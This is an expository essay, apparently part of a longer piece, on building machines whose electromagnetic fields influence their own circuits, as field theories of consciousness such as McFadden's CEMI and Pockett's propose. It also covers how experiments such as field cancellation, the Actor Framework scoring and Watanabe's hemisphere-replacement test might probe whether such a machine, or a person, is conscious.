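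Real neurons are dipoles, so their fields fade faster with distance than a point source's. But in models with realistic cell shapes, *Contribution of the Axon Initial Segment to Action Potentials Recorded Extracellularly* found that the potential sometimes rose abruptly with distance, most likely where a dendrite passed close by.

A sink 100 micrometres behind the source reduces the field 50 micrometres in front of the source by only 11%, but the loss grows with distance. Producing a field of 2 millivolts per millimetre at half a millimetre would take about 1,900 synchronised, isolated point sources, or about 6,200 synchronised pairs of sources and sinks.

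A designer could avoid most of this loss by putting the sources in one flat sheet and the sinks in another. If the sheets are much wider than the gap between them, the current flows straight across and the field in the gap is

E = J / σ

Here J is the current per unit area. A field of 2 millivolts per millimetre needs 0.6 microamperes per square millimetre. Sources of 1 nanoampere can supply this at a density of 600 per square millimetre, or one every 40 micrometres. The field is nearly the same throughout the gap instead of fading with distance from a source. The cortex roughly has this arrangement because its pyramidal cells stand parallel. A large network might need fewer sources, since *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* cites a threshold of 0.5 millivolts per millimetre for activity in brain slices.

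A uniform field can carry only one value at a time. Carrying more requires different parts of the sheet to vary separately, but fine patterns in a quasi-static field fade quickly with distance. At 50 micrometres from the sheet, a pattern that repeats every 100 micrometres keeps about 4% of its strength, while one that repeats every 50 micrometres keeps 0.2%. A chip 1 centimetre square could therefore send roughly 10,000 separate values to receivers at that distance. Receivers 1 micrometre away could pick up about 25 million, but each would respond almost entirely to the sources directly beneath it, so a short wire could do the same job. The designer has to choose between a field that combines information from many sources and one that preserves detail.

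Waves can carry detail further, but the detail can't be much finer than half a wavelength. At 10 gigahertz, half a wavelength in silicon is about 4 millimetres, so a 2-centimetre-square chip fits only about 20 separate positions. Light would allow billions, which favours the optical parts on McFadden's list.

### Making receivers sensitive enough

Two electrodes 0.1 millimetres apart in a field of 2 millivolts per millimetre differ by 0.2 millivolts. Suppose this voltage controls a transistor operating below its threshold, where the current depends exponentially on the voltage:

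I ∝ e^(V / nV_T)

V_T is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and n is usually between 1 and 1.5. An extra 0.2 millivolts raises the current by 0.5% to 0.8%. Doubling the current would take at least 18 millivolts, 90 times as much.

The field therefore cannot switch the transistor on, but it can bias it, much as it biases a neuron that is close to firing. The voltages are also similar in size. Jæger and Tveito simulated two pyramidal neurons whose axons came within 1 micrometre of each other, and a spike in one changed the potential outside the other by about 0.2 millivolts.

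A bias this small can still affect timing. Suppose the transistor's current charges a capacitor, and the circuit emits a pulse and resets whenever the capacitor reaches a set voltage. If the field increases the current by 0.8%, the circuit gets one pulse ahead of an identical circuit outside the field after about 130 pulses. *The goo that binds us* reports a comparable effect in models of neurons, where fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre shift spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds.

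Transistors can also imitate the ion channels that make neurons sensitive to voltage. Stanford's *Our Technology* describes a chip that reproduces a channel's response to voltage with as few as eight transistors, and a computer can adjust the circuit's voltages to match different types of channel. Hales could use such circuits as the receiving half of an artificial membrane. But the circuits respond to voltages on wires, so he would have to connect them to the surrounding field and make their output current follow the same path as a neuron's.

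Adjustable sensitivity would be useful because a designer cannot know in advance how strong the field will be at every receiver. Some neurons seem to have an equivalent. McFadden cites a 2025 study of fruit flies in which one type of membrane channel tuned how strongly taste neurons responded to each other's fields. The human version of the channel, HCN2, could replace the fly's.

### Noise, shielding and packing

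The random motion of electrons makes the voltage on any capacitor fluctuate by about

√(kT / C)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. The voltage on a 1-femtofarad input, which is large for a modern transistor, fluctuates by about 2 millivolts, ten times the signal from the field. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take a capacitance of 10 picofarads. With a thin oxide that has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads per square micrometre, the receiver would be about 32 micrometres wide, wider than many neurons' cell bodies. A modern processor fits roughly 100,000 transistors into that area.

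A smaller receiver could average its signal over time, but it would be slower. Averaging 10,000 inputs of 1 femtofarad would also work, but it would save no space because their total capacitance is again 10 picofarads. A receiver for brain-strength fields therefore cannot be both as small and as fast as an ordinary logic gate.

Heat and electrical activity elsewhere on the chip add larger disturbances. The current of a transistor below threshold typically changes by several percent per degree, so warming it by a tenth of a degree could have as much effect as the field. Supply voltages often dip by tens of millivolts when many gates switch at once, and transistors made to the same design can differ by several millivolts. A matched pair of transistors, one for each electrode, would cancel most disturbances that affect both equally, but their fixed differences would still need calibration.

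Outside interference is less of a problem for a machine filled with conducting liquid, because the liquid's charges rearrange themselves to oppose a slow external electric field. For a ball of liquid as conductive as brain tissue, the field inside is about 3ωε₀/σ times the field outside, where ω is the field's angular frequency, ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space and σ is the liquid's conductivity. At the 50 hertz of mains electricity, the field inside is about 36 million times weaker than the field outside. A strong household field of 100 volts per metre would be about 700,000 times weaker inside the liquid than the 2 millivolts per millimetre the machine uses.

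The machine's own digital wires are a greater source of interference. When a wire switches by 1 volt, less than one part in 50,000 of that change can reach the receiver if the interference is to stay below a tenth of the signal. Chip designers usually protect sensitive parts with grounded metal layers, but metal also weakens the useful field. A large metal layer 10 micrometres beneath a source and a receiver 50 micrometres apart would cancel about 80% of the field between them in the direction parallel to the layer. Shielding therefore has to go around the digital wires or outside the whole machine, and the sources and receivers need clear space between them, which a chipmaker would normally fill with more circuits.

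Microwave machines avoid some of these difficulties because their designers can use much stronger signals and put the whole device in a metal case. Strong signals would make the machine's conditions less like the brain's, but McFadden's theory sets no upper limit on the field's strength.

### Closing the loop

In the transistor example, a field at full strength changes a receiver's current by at most 0.8%. If each receiver drove one of the sources directly, the field would change by 0.8% on the first trip round the loop and by about 0.006% on the second. To sustain the effect, the circuit between receiver and source would have to amplify the change about 130 times. Ordinary electronics can do this easily, but they would amplify the receiver's noise by the same factor.

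A weaker field can influence a circuit that already produces regular pulses, because small shifts in timing build up. Jæger and Tveito simulated two Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, that fire spontaneously about 32 times a second. The cells had no synapses or other direct connections, came within 1 micrometre of each other, and started 5 milliseconds out of step. They synchronised after about 8 seconds, so each spike closed the gap by about 20 microseconds on average. With 5 micrometres between them, they settled about 1.2 milliseconds out of step.

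Lowering the conductivity of the fluid made the coupling stronger, as E = I / (4πσr²) predicts. At a fifth of the normal conductivity, the two Purkinje cells synchronised in less than a second, and at a tenth they synchronised after about five spikes. One cell could make a quiet neighbour fire only when the conductivity was a twentieth of normal for the Purkinje cells and a fiftieth for the pyramidal cells. Jæger and Tveito consider such low values unlikely in healthy tissue, but an engineer could choose a liquid with a conductivity that low.

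The best liquid depends on the device, however. Diluting the liquid weakened the coupling in the electrolyte array, so a designer who wanted strong fields from a poorly conducting liquid would need receivers that take in very little charge.

A slow-field machine would also be limited in speed. *LFPy* treats neural fields as quasi-static up to a few thousand hertz, and the usual models treat tissue as a simple resistor over about the same range. Designers can rely on these approximations in that range, but a machine operating there would run about a million times slower than a processor with a clock of several gigahertz, and would have to compensate by doing much more in parallel.

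### A way to learn

HyDEMF has no training method, partly because geometry sets the connection strengths in a field layer, as it does in the electrolyte array. A layer with 1,000 sources and 1,000 receivers has a million connection strengths, but the designer can adjust only how strongly each source transmits and each receiver responds, which gives 2,000 settings. In a wired network with an adjustable element at each crossing, the designer could change all million strengths separately.

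A rule from physics called reciprocity provides part of a learning method. In an ordinary conducting medium, a current at point A produces the same potential at point B as the same current at B would produce at A. *Predicting neural responses to intra- and extra-cranial electric brain stimulation* uses reciprocity to predict how neurons respond to electrodes.

If each receiver in a field-based machine could also transmit, then after a wrong answer the receivers would send out currents proportional to their errors. The potential at each source would be the sum of those errors, each weighted by the source's effect on the receiver that made it. Backpropagation calculates the same sum for a linear layer, but here it would arise physically in the medium. The machine would still have to store the result and update its 2,000 settings, and every source would also have to act as a sensitive receiver.

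Gkoupidenis and colleagues mention that some materials related to their polymer keep a memory of past signals. Patches made from these materials could store the settings, so past activity would change how strongly each patch transmitted or responded. The reported array used patches without lasting memory, and its makers did not train it.

### Whether each proposal can be built

Devices that influence one another through a shared medium already exist at small scale. The electrolyte array is the clearest engineered example in a conducting liquid, and artificial neurons such as those from Northwestern University and USC Viterbi could supply realistic timing for the sources. A laboratory could probably combine about 20 sources and receivers in a dish of salt solution and make them shift each other's timing, which would require carefully designed electronics but no new physics.

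A small version of HyDEMF also looks possible. Two antennas, a detector and a transistor that switches on their combined signal would be enough for the loop in the red-ball example. McFadden also recommends simulating the fields of candidate circuits and comparing them with models of living neurons, which engineers could do before making any hardware. They could not yet design a full hybrid computer expected to produce general intelligence, because McFadden's design leaves too much unspecified and has no learning method.

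Hales's proposal is harder to build in the form he describes, and it still has no published prototype. Hales and Ericson wrote in 2022 that they could find no inorganic device that replicated the fields of neural membrane. Hales wrote in December 2024 that no inorganic replica of the brain existed, and in October 2025 he was still posting calculated fields of a single pyramidal cell.

Nothing in the physics prevents artificial neurons shaped like pyramidal cells from producing a coarse copy of the brain's field, one that matches it tens of micrometres from each cell in a conducting liquid. Copying the field within and beside each ion channel would be much harder, because the pore is so narrow and the channel changes shape as it opens. It is unclear whether a coarse copy would satisfy Hales, since he has not established how much of the fine structure matters.

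### Why engineers may not want one

Wires carry signals more reliably than fields do. A logic signal on a wire can swing by about 1 volt, 5,000 times the 0.2 millivolts that a receiver gets from the field. A wire also carries the signal only where the designer routes it, and a metal layer can shield the wire without weakening the signal.

Wires also use less energy than a field. For 1 cubic millimetre of liquid between two sheets, 600 sources of 1 nanoampere running from a 1-volt supply would use 6 nanojoules in a 10-millisecond pulse. About 1,000 receivers, each 0.1 millimetres across, would fit into that space. A single branching wire about 100 millimetres long could reach them all, and charging it to 1 volt would take about 0.02 nanojoules, 300 times less. The wire would deliver the same information because the field between the sheets is uniform. Lowering the supply voltage would increase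 the wire's advantage, because it reduces the wire's energy use proportionally more. The field would use less energy only if the pulses were shorter than about 30 microseconds.

This estimate does not apply to every use of fields. Light and microwaves are useful for very fast signals, and fields can reach living cells that a designer cannot wire individually. But neither use requires a closed loop in which the field changes the circuits that generate it.

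Engineers would have a reason to build that loop if it brought a measurable gain, such as lower energy use or fewer errors than the best wired circuit on the same task. Showing that the machine does worse with its field cancelled would not establish such a gain, because a designer can make any circuit depend on a weak signal that a wire could carry better.

Researchers who want to test a field theory of consciousness could accept a much less efficient machine, because they would be studying the field itself and could not replace it with wires. Hales's shortage of money suggests that such research has not yet attracted much funding.

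## How anyone could test whether such a machine is conscious

To test whether a field-based machine was conscious, researchers would have to ask whether its field changes what it does, whether it meets the conditions set by a field theory of consciousness, and whether that theory is true. Ordinary measurements could show whether the field has an effect. Checking whether the machine meets a theory's conditions is harder because theorists have not finished specifying them, and researchers have no agreed way to find out whether any theory of consciousness is true.

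### Whether the field does any work

In a field-off control, experimenters leave the wiring unchanged and cancel or shield the field. They could try this on a dish of salt water containing about 20 sources and receivers. An amplifier would measure the field at each receiver and inject an opposing current, much as Durand's laboratory did in slices of mouse brain. The original field and the field from the injected current would add to zero at the receivers while the sources kept pulsing.

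A metal shield between the sources and receivers would be simpler, but it would also change how easily current leaves the sources, so the circuit might behave differently even if the receivers had never responded to the field.

The current injected to cancel the field also warms the liquid. Experimenters can check for this by reversing the current, which doubles the field. If a receiver naturally pulses 100 times a second and the field speeds it up by 0.8%, it should pulse 100.8 times a second with the field on, 100 with it cancelled and 101.6 with it doubled. Warming would shift the cancelled and doubled runs in the same direction, so it could not produce this pattern.

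The effect would be easy to detect, because the field adds 8 pulses in ten seconds. If the gaps between pulses vary randomly by 5%, that variation shifts the total by only about 1.6 pulses.

McFadden's theory requires the conscious field to drive actions, so the change must also reach the machine's output. The machine should perform a task differently when experimenters cancel the field, and recover when they restore it. If its output never changed, it would fail the requirement. Passing would show much less, because fields also influence neurons in slices of brain tissue, and that does not show that a slice has experiences.

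### Whether the machine meets a theory's conditions

*The "Actor Framework" for artificial consciousness* (Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven questions that a theory should answer before anyone uses it to design or assess a conscious machine. Three of the four authors, including Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, belong to the Qualia Research Institute in California. Chris Percy is also at the University of Derby, and Alexander Winkler-Schwartz is at Stony Brook University in New York. The paper is a manuscript on the Institute of Noetic Sciences website, with no journal listed.

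The team searched a database of academic papers and an online catalogue of more than 300 theories of consciousness, and asked language models for suggestions. They ended up with 21 field theories. Some of these involve fields that physics does not recognise, such as Rupert Sheldrake's "morphic" fields.

They scored each theory's answer to each question from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means little or no discussion, 1 means a general principle or analogy, and 2 means a clear idea without a precise mechanism. A score of 3 means a specific mechanism with some measurable quantities, 4 means an answer complete enough to assess both people and machines, and 5 means an answer that experiments have validated. The table gives the scores for the three theorists discussed earlier.

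| Question | McFadden | Pockett | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum condition for any experience? | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| What makes experiences more complex? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Where does one experience end and another begin? | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| How does information cross that boundary? | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| What determines the content of an experience? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| What can the conscious entity do? | 3 | Not applicable | 0 |
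| What kinds of moral actor could result? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 21 theories scored 3 or higher on at least one question, but none scored 5. Pockett's 4 was the only score above 3. The scores are the authors' own judgements of how detailed each theory is, not of how likely it is to be true.

Hales is not among the 21. He and Ericson say their claim is not a theory of consciousness, so there are no conditions anyone could check his chip against.

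With McFadden's help, Percy and colleagues worked out what an engineer would have to measure under the CEMI theory, including field strength. McFadden's figure of 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre is for fields that affect neurons. Applying it directly to machines would give absurd results, because a strong household field of 100 volts per metre is 25 to 50 times as strong. Percy and colleagues suggest listing every component that influences the machine's output and checking which of them respond to the machine's fields. The answer would be a matter of degree, because a weak field might switch one component that was already close to switching and leave billions of others unaffected.

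This indicator should also be limited to fields that several separate components produce together. Otherwise it would include every laptop, which both McFadden and Percy and colleagues want to exclude, because an ordinary transistor switches in response to the electric field of its own control electrode.

The other indicator is complexity, but McFadden has not chosen a way to measure it. Percy and colleagues list several candidates, including how varied the field's pattern is across space, how unpredictable it is over time, and how rich its mix of frequencies is. Such measures can give results that don't fit any sensible idea of a thought. Suppose a field is positive at half of 100 points and negative at the rest. A simple entropy measure that counts only how often each value occurs gives 1 bit per point, whether the points form a picture of a face, two plain blocks or a random scatter. A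 measure that also depends on the arrangement would usually be highest for the random scatter.

McFadden says that conscious brain states carry information that correlates with the outside world, which would exclude random noise. An engineer would then have to compare the machine's field with what the machine was perceiving, because measuring the field's complexity alone would not be enough.

Percy and colleagues propose two ways to collect data on the machine's electromagnetic field. Small probes could record the three electric and three magnetic values of the field at each point, although it would be difficult to make them small enough and keep them from disturbing the field. Sampling a cube 1 centimetre across every 50 micrometres would produce 48 million values at each instant, six for each of 8 million points. Engineers could instead simulate the whole machine from its circuit diagrams,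 using software that solves Maxwell's equations step by step.

That kind of full-wave simulation suits a microwave machine better than a slow one. With a 10-micrometre grid and some air in the model, the usual method can advance at most about 0.02 picoseconds per step, so simulating a single 1-millisecond spike would take about 50 billion steps. For a quasi-static field, the formulas neuroscientists already use would need far less computation.

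Even with complete data, researchers would still have to decide where to set the threshold for consciousness. Many field theories, including McFadden's, count a field as conscious when it stands out from background noise. Percy and colleagues object that a machine could then become conscious or unconscious just because its surroundings changed, and that noise would make parts of it flicker across the threshold. They prefer boundaries based on the field's topology, using the closed pockets that Percy and Gómez-Emilsson proposed in 2023. The flickering problem is real, though their criticism of thresholds also supports their own theory.

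### Pockett's charge pattern

Susan Pockett gives the most specific description of a conscious field. In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), she argues that all neural processing is unconscious and that an experience is a spatial pattern in the electromagnetic field this processing produces.

Her argument starts from the order of events after a sight or sound. Signals first reach the sensory cortex within about 20 milliseconds, mostly through star-shaped cells in its fourth layer. The branches of these cells point in all directions, so their fields largely cancel. If the signal is strong enough, it spreads to other areas, which start sending signals back about 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus. This feedback arrives near the surface of the cortex, on the long parallel branches of pyramidal cells, so the fields it produces add up. When researchers use magnetic pulses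 to block the visual cortex around that time, people do not consciously see the stimulus.

Pockett concludes that the large field produced during feedback is the experience. But someone who thinks the feedback itself is the experience can accept the same findings, because the feedback and the field occur together in the brain.

She also suggested that conscious fields, unlike unconscious ones, would be negative, then positive, then neutral, then positive again from the surface of the cortex down. She expected a different pattern in the motor cortex, which lacks the fourth layer and, she thinks, does not produce experiences. Recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys only partly matched this pattern. The early signal was small, as she had predicted, but the later negative region extended much deeper than expected, and the positive region appeared only in the lowest layers. As of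 2017, nobody had tested her prediction for the motor cortex.

The field must also be strong enough. Pockett and her colleagues estimated a minimum power of about 50 square microvolts per hertz between 1 and 100 hertz. If that is the average over the whole range, it corresponds to a typical signal of about 70 microvolts. A strong field is not enough by itself, since the brain produces very large slow waves in dreamless sleep.

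Pockett expects that hardware producing the right pattern would be just as conscious as a brain. She suggests either rebuilding the brain's structure in silicon or crossing several beams of radiation so that they interfere and create the pattern at a distance.

The beams would produce the wrong kind of pattern. To make features half a millimetre wide, they would need a wavelength of about 1 millimetre, or a frequency of about 300 gigahertz in air. Interference would then create bright and dark spots, and the field in each bright spot would reverse direction hundreds of billions of times a second, whereas regions of Pockett's pattern stay positive or negative for many milliseconds.

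A cruder device made of four fine metal meshes, stacked a few tenths of a millimetre apart in salt water, would come closer. The meshes could hold the four layers at the right voltages, and a signal generator could vary those voltages at the right speed. If an experience required only the pattern and minimum power, this device would have one, but it could not report it. Pockett adds that differences across the surface of the cortex determine which experience occurs, so the meshes would need finer control to produce a particular one.

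### Cancelling the field in a person's cortex

Pockett wants to test her theory on people because they can say what they experience. She proposed the experiment in 2012 and wrote in 2017 that she had repeatedly failed to find anywhere to do it. Percy and colleagues still described it as a proposal in 2025.

Some patients with epilepsy already have electrodes in their brains so that surgeons can find the source of their seizures. An experimenter would play a click to one of these patients and measure the local field potential it produced at one spot in the auditory cortex. On later trials, a computer would inject just enough current into the fluid at that spot to keep the voltage from changing. The experimenter would then ask whether the patient heard the click.

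Pockett also proposes checking that the synapses still work. If they do, the injected current should be an upside-down copy of the field potential that the click normally produces. Too much current would stop the synapses from working, and too little would leave some of the field in place. Her assumption that the synapses would keep working is reasonable, because the voltage driving current through an open synapse is typically about 70 millivolts, so a change of 0.2 millivolts outside the cell would alter that current by about 0.3%.

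However, one electrode could not remove the field from a whole region. Suppose a click changes the voltage by 200 microvolts throughout a small patch of cortex. The injected current's effect is inversely proportional to distance from the electrode, so if it cancels the change exactly at 50 micrometres, it leaves 100 microvolts at 100 micrometres and 200 microvolts of the opposite sign at 25 micrometres. Cancelling the change throughout the patch would take many closely spaced electrodes, each with its own controlled current.

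The result would be easiest to interpret if the patient still heard the click. Pockett thinks the field has to act on the neurons that produced it, since otherwise nobody could report an experience, although her theory is usually described as one in which consciousness has no effects. If a patient reliably heard clicks with the field fully cancelled, that would therefore be strong evidence against her theory.

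If cancelling the field stopped the patient from hearing the click, Pockett would count this as persuasive evidence that the field is the experience. But the patient's answer depends on the neurons that control speech, so it could change only if cancelling the field changed what some neurons did. Someone who thinks consciousness is in the neurons could then say that the field had only been helping the neurons process the sound. If cancelling the field didn't change any neuron's behaviour, the patient would give the usual answer whether or not the experience had gone.

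The experiment would still be worth doing, because most neuroscientists would be surprised if people stopped consciously hearing a sound while their synapses worked normally. That result would show that the brain's own field matters for perception in people, which experiments on brain slices cannot show.

Percy and colleagues describe a related proposal by Joachim Keppler, whose theory involves the lowest-energy state of the electromagnetic field. He suggests enclosing columns of cells in the touch area of the cortex with thin, perfectly conducting plates and stimulating the matching part of the body, and he predicts that the person would feel nothing. But the plates would also suppress the ordinary electric fields between columns, so numbness would fit Pockett's and McFadden's theories as well as Keppler's. The plates would probably also cut the many nerve fibres that run sideways through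 the cortex.

### Outside fields and people's reports

McFadden predicts that external fields should influence particular decisions. When someone responds to a signal, EEG recordings show characteristic waves, including the P300, which accompanies higher-level processing. McFadden expects that a suitably shaped radio or microwave field could strengthen or inhibit the response, depending on the field's frequency and its timing relative to the wave.

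The dependence on timing makes this a good experiment. Microwaves heat tissue equally whether the field rises or falls as the brain's wave rises, so heating could not explain opposite effects on the response. The choice of frequency is odd, though, because McFadden himself says that phone signals are unlikely to affect slow brain rhythms. Slowly changing currents through electrodes would be more likely to work.

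He also needs to specify in advance which field shape should work. Otherwise, he could explain any failure by saying that the shape was wrong. He says that magnetic stimulation can disrupt thoughts but cannot form coherent ones, because its fields are meaningless to the brain. Success would confirm that fields influence neurons, which rival theories can also accept.

People's reports are another kind of evidence. McFadden predicts that people who control devices through EEG signals will feel they are willing the devices' actions, and he cites users of a commercial headset who describe it as "natural". That is weak support, because people also feel in control of a familiar car or computer mouse. A better test would give people two equally fast and accurate devices, one responding to their brain's field and the other to signals from individual neurons or muscles, and ask how much control they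 felt over each.

Percy and colleagues propose tests that don't need a device. If McFadden is right, people should report a sense of agency when the field is strong enough to affect neurons. Fields in the motor cortex should reach that strength in the fifth of a second before a voluntary finger movement begins, and they should have larger effects during a demanding video game than while the mind wanders. Pockett predicts something different for the finger movement because she thinks the brain starts voluntary movements unconsciously. Measuring the motor cortex could therefore help decide between the two field theories, even if it could not show that either was right.

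All these tests depend on people saying what they experienced. Hales and Ericson call such reports "a highly curated form of hearsay evidence", because nobody else can check the experience. The tasks can also mislead. According to Neuroscience News, researchers have argued that common methods, such as hiding an image by quickly showing another, disturb the brain's general processing as well as the person's awareness. An experiment that cancelled a field would therefore need to show that the brain could still process the stimulus in ways that do not require awareness.

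### Whether building the machine would prove the theory

McFadden thinks the only definitive proof of a theory of consciousness would be to use its principles to create an artificial consciousness. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he did not understand what he could not create. But creating something is proof only if people can tell that they have succeeded, as they can with an engine by seeing it turn.

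If a team built HyDEMF and it reported being in pain, its antennas, detectors and transistors would still be obeying ordinary physics, so it would give the same report whether or not its field was conscious. The report is therefore as likely if the CEMI theory is false as if it is true, and someone who gave the theory a 5% chance of being true would have no reason to change that figure.

If McFadden's theory is right, the machine's behavior cannot show whether it is conscious. Experimenters could cancel the field at every receiver and use separate wires to supply the 0.2 millivolts that the field would have produced there. Every transistor would switch exactly as before, so the machine would behave identically and still report being in pain. Under his theory, it would no longer be conscious, because the wires would have replaced the shared field. A digital simulation of the whole machine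 could give the same answers, and he would call that unconscious too.

McFadden claims that only conscious machines can have general intelligence. If he is right, behaviour would be relevant to testing for consciousness if a field machine had some ability that digital machines always lacked. The abilities of existing digital systems count against his claim.

Hales plans to compare his chip with a simulation. The comparison would be more informative with two simulations, one that ignores the field and one that calculates its effects. If the chip matched only the second, the field would affect signalling in a way that known physics explains. If it matched neither, the simulations would be missing something. Neither result would show whether the chip has experiences, because the comparison covers only signalling.

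*An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Hales, 2009) had earlier proposed a behavioural test in which a machine must do science by discovering a law of nature in a situation new to both the machine and its testers. Hales argues that a machine that succeeded must be conscious, because scientists depend on conscious observation. A human scientist would be the control who should pass, and a purely computational system could be the control that should fail if computation alone cannot produce consciousness.

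Hales rejects the objection that one can imagine an unconscious machine passing. He argues that physicists accepted the neutrino because of its effects, and nobody overturned that conclusion by imagining the effects without the particle. But physicists had a well-tested theory connecting neutrinos to their effects, whereas Hales's comparison assumes the link between consciousness and passing that the test is supposed to show. His computational control is useful because it could expose a flaw in the test. If a digital system passed, either computation could produce consciousness or doing science did not require it, and the test could not show which.

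An engineer could check whether the machine's field meets the conditions McFadden's theory sets for consciousness, without considering behaviour. This would be circular as a test of the theory, because it assumes that McFadden's definition of consciousness is right. By the same reasoning, any piece of warm metal would confirm a theory that warm metal is conscious.

Testing a machine against several theories of consciousness reduces the reliance on any one of them. Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* describes a checklist for AI systems that draws on a range of theories because researchers do not agree on the right one. Such a checklist would not help to establish a field theory, however. A field machine and its digital simulation would score the same on theories based on information processing, so only the field theory under test would distinguish them.

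The circularity would be less of a problem if a field theory had first succeeded in people. Experiments like Pockett's could support the theory without relying on any machine, and engineers could then apply it to hardware, though that step would still be uncertain. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) notes that research on the brain processes that accompany consciousness gives little guidance about artificial systems. Evidence from people could show that a certain field accompanies experience in a brain, but not whether salt water, parallel neurons or a frequency of 40 cycles a second was essential. Percy and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove that something is conscious, but argue that evidence can still make people more or less confident that it is.

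### Joining a machine to a brain

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), Masataka Watanabe of the University of Tokyo proposes a test that would let a person find out directly whether a machine is conscious. He took the idea from split-brain patients, who on the usual account have a separate stream of consciousness in each half of the brain. Each half normally processes the opposite side of the visual field. If two biological halves can combine their experiences, he reasons, a biological half might do the same with an artificial one.

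In the test, a machine would replace one hemisphere of a person's brain. According to a University of Tokyo page on the project, surgeons would cut the three bundles of fibres that connect the hemispheres and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow back onto the sheet, which would pass signals in both directions. If the person then saw the side of the visual field that the machine handled, Watanabe would conclude that the machine was conscious.

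The surgery would be extreme, and the main bundle alone contains about 200 million fibres. Watanabe (2024) still presents the test in *Creating Conscious Machines* as a way to check proposed laws of consciousness by "seeing for ourselves". Recent papers on the University of Tokyo's *研究業績* (research achievements) page cover topics such as how the visual cortex responds to brightness illusions and how rats start actions.

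Watanabe's proposal challenges field theories because his preferred machine is a large network of simulated spiking neurons, not a field generator. If such a network, running on ordinary chips, gave someone normal vision on one side, McFadden and Pockett would have to explain how a supposedly unconscious device had done it. If the person saw nothing on that side, McFadden and Pockett could say that the network lacked the right field, but a poor connection could have the same result.

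The test could not tell a field machine from a perfect digital copy of it. If both sent the same signals across the fibres, the biological hemisphere would respond in the same way. The person would describe the same view with either device, even if the copy had no experience.

The biological hemisphere might also use the signals to construct an experience of the missing side by itself, just as an implant that sends signals to the brain can produce flashes of light without being conscious. In 2014 Watanabe argued that his design avoids the limitations of existing implants because it copies the natural connections between the hemispheres. Whether it does depends on how much of the visual scene those connections carry.

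Field theories suggest a version of the test without wires. A device placed against the cortex could produce a field that affects nearby neurons and respond to the field those neurons produce. On McFadden's theory, the device and the neurons might then share one conscious field. The person might notice something new, but electrical stimulation, which affects neurons in much the same way, can also cause unusual sensations.

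### The risk of creating experiences by accident

Percy and colleagues warn that worry about digital systems could distract people from other machines. They suggest that, if the CEMI theory is right, people should watch programmable wave computers, intelligent metasurfaces and networks of light-based oscillators, which engineers are developing for unrelated reasons.

Field theories provide those engineers with almost no guidance on how to treat such a device. Eighteen of the 21 theories scored 0 on the question about moral actors, and the other three scored 1. Percy and colleagues also find that field theories either do not explain what makes an experience pleasant or painful, or explain it in an ad hoc way. An engineer who found a complex field that influenced a machine's circuits could not tell from the CEMI theory whether the machine was suffering, or whether switching off the field would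 harm or help it.

McFadden asks whether a machine like HyDEMF could feel happiness, sadness or pain, and how anyone could verify this. He thinks only a conscious AI could answer, so someone would have to build one before knowing what it would feel. Percy and colleagues instead want theorists to answer all seven questions before anyone uses a theory to design a conscious machine.
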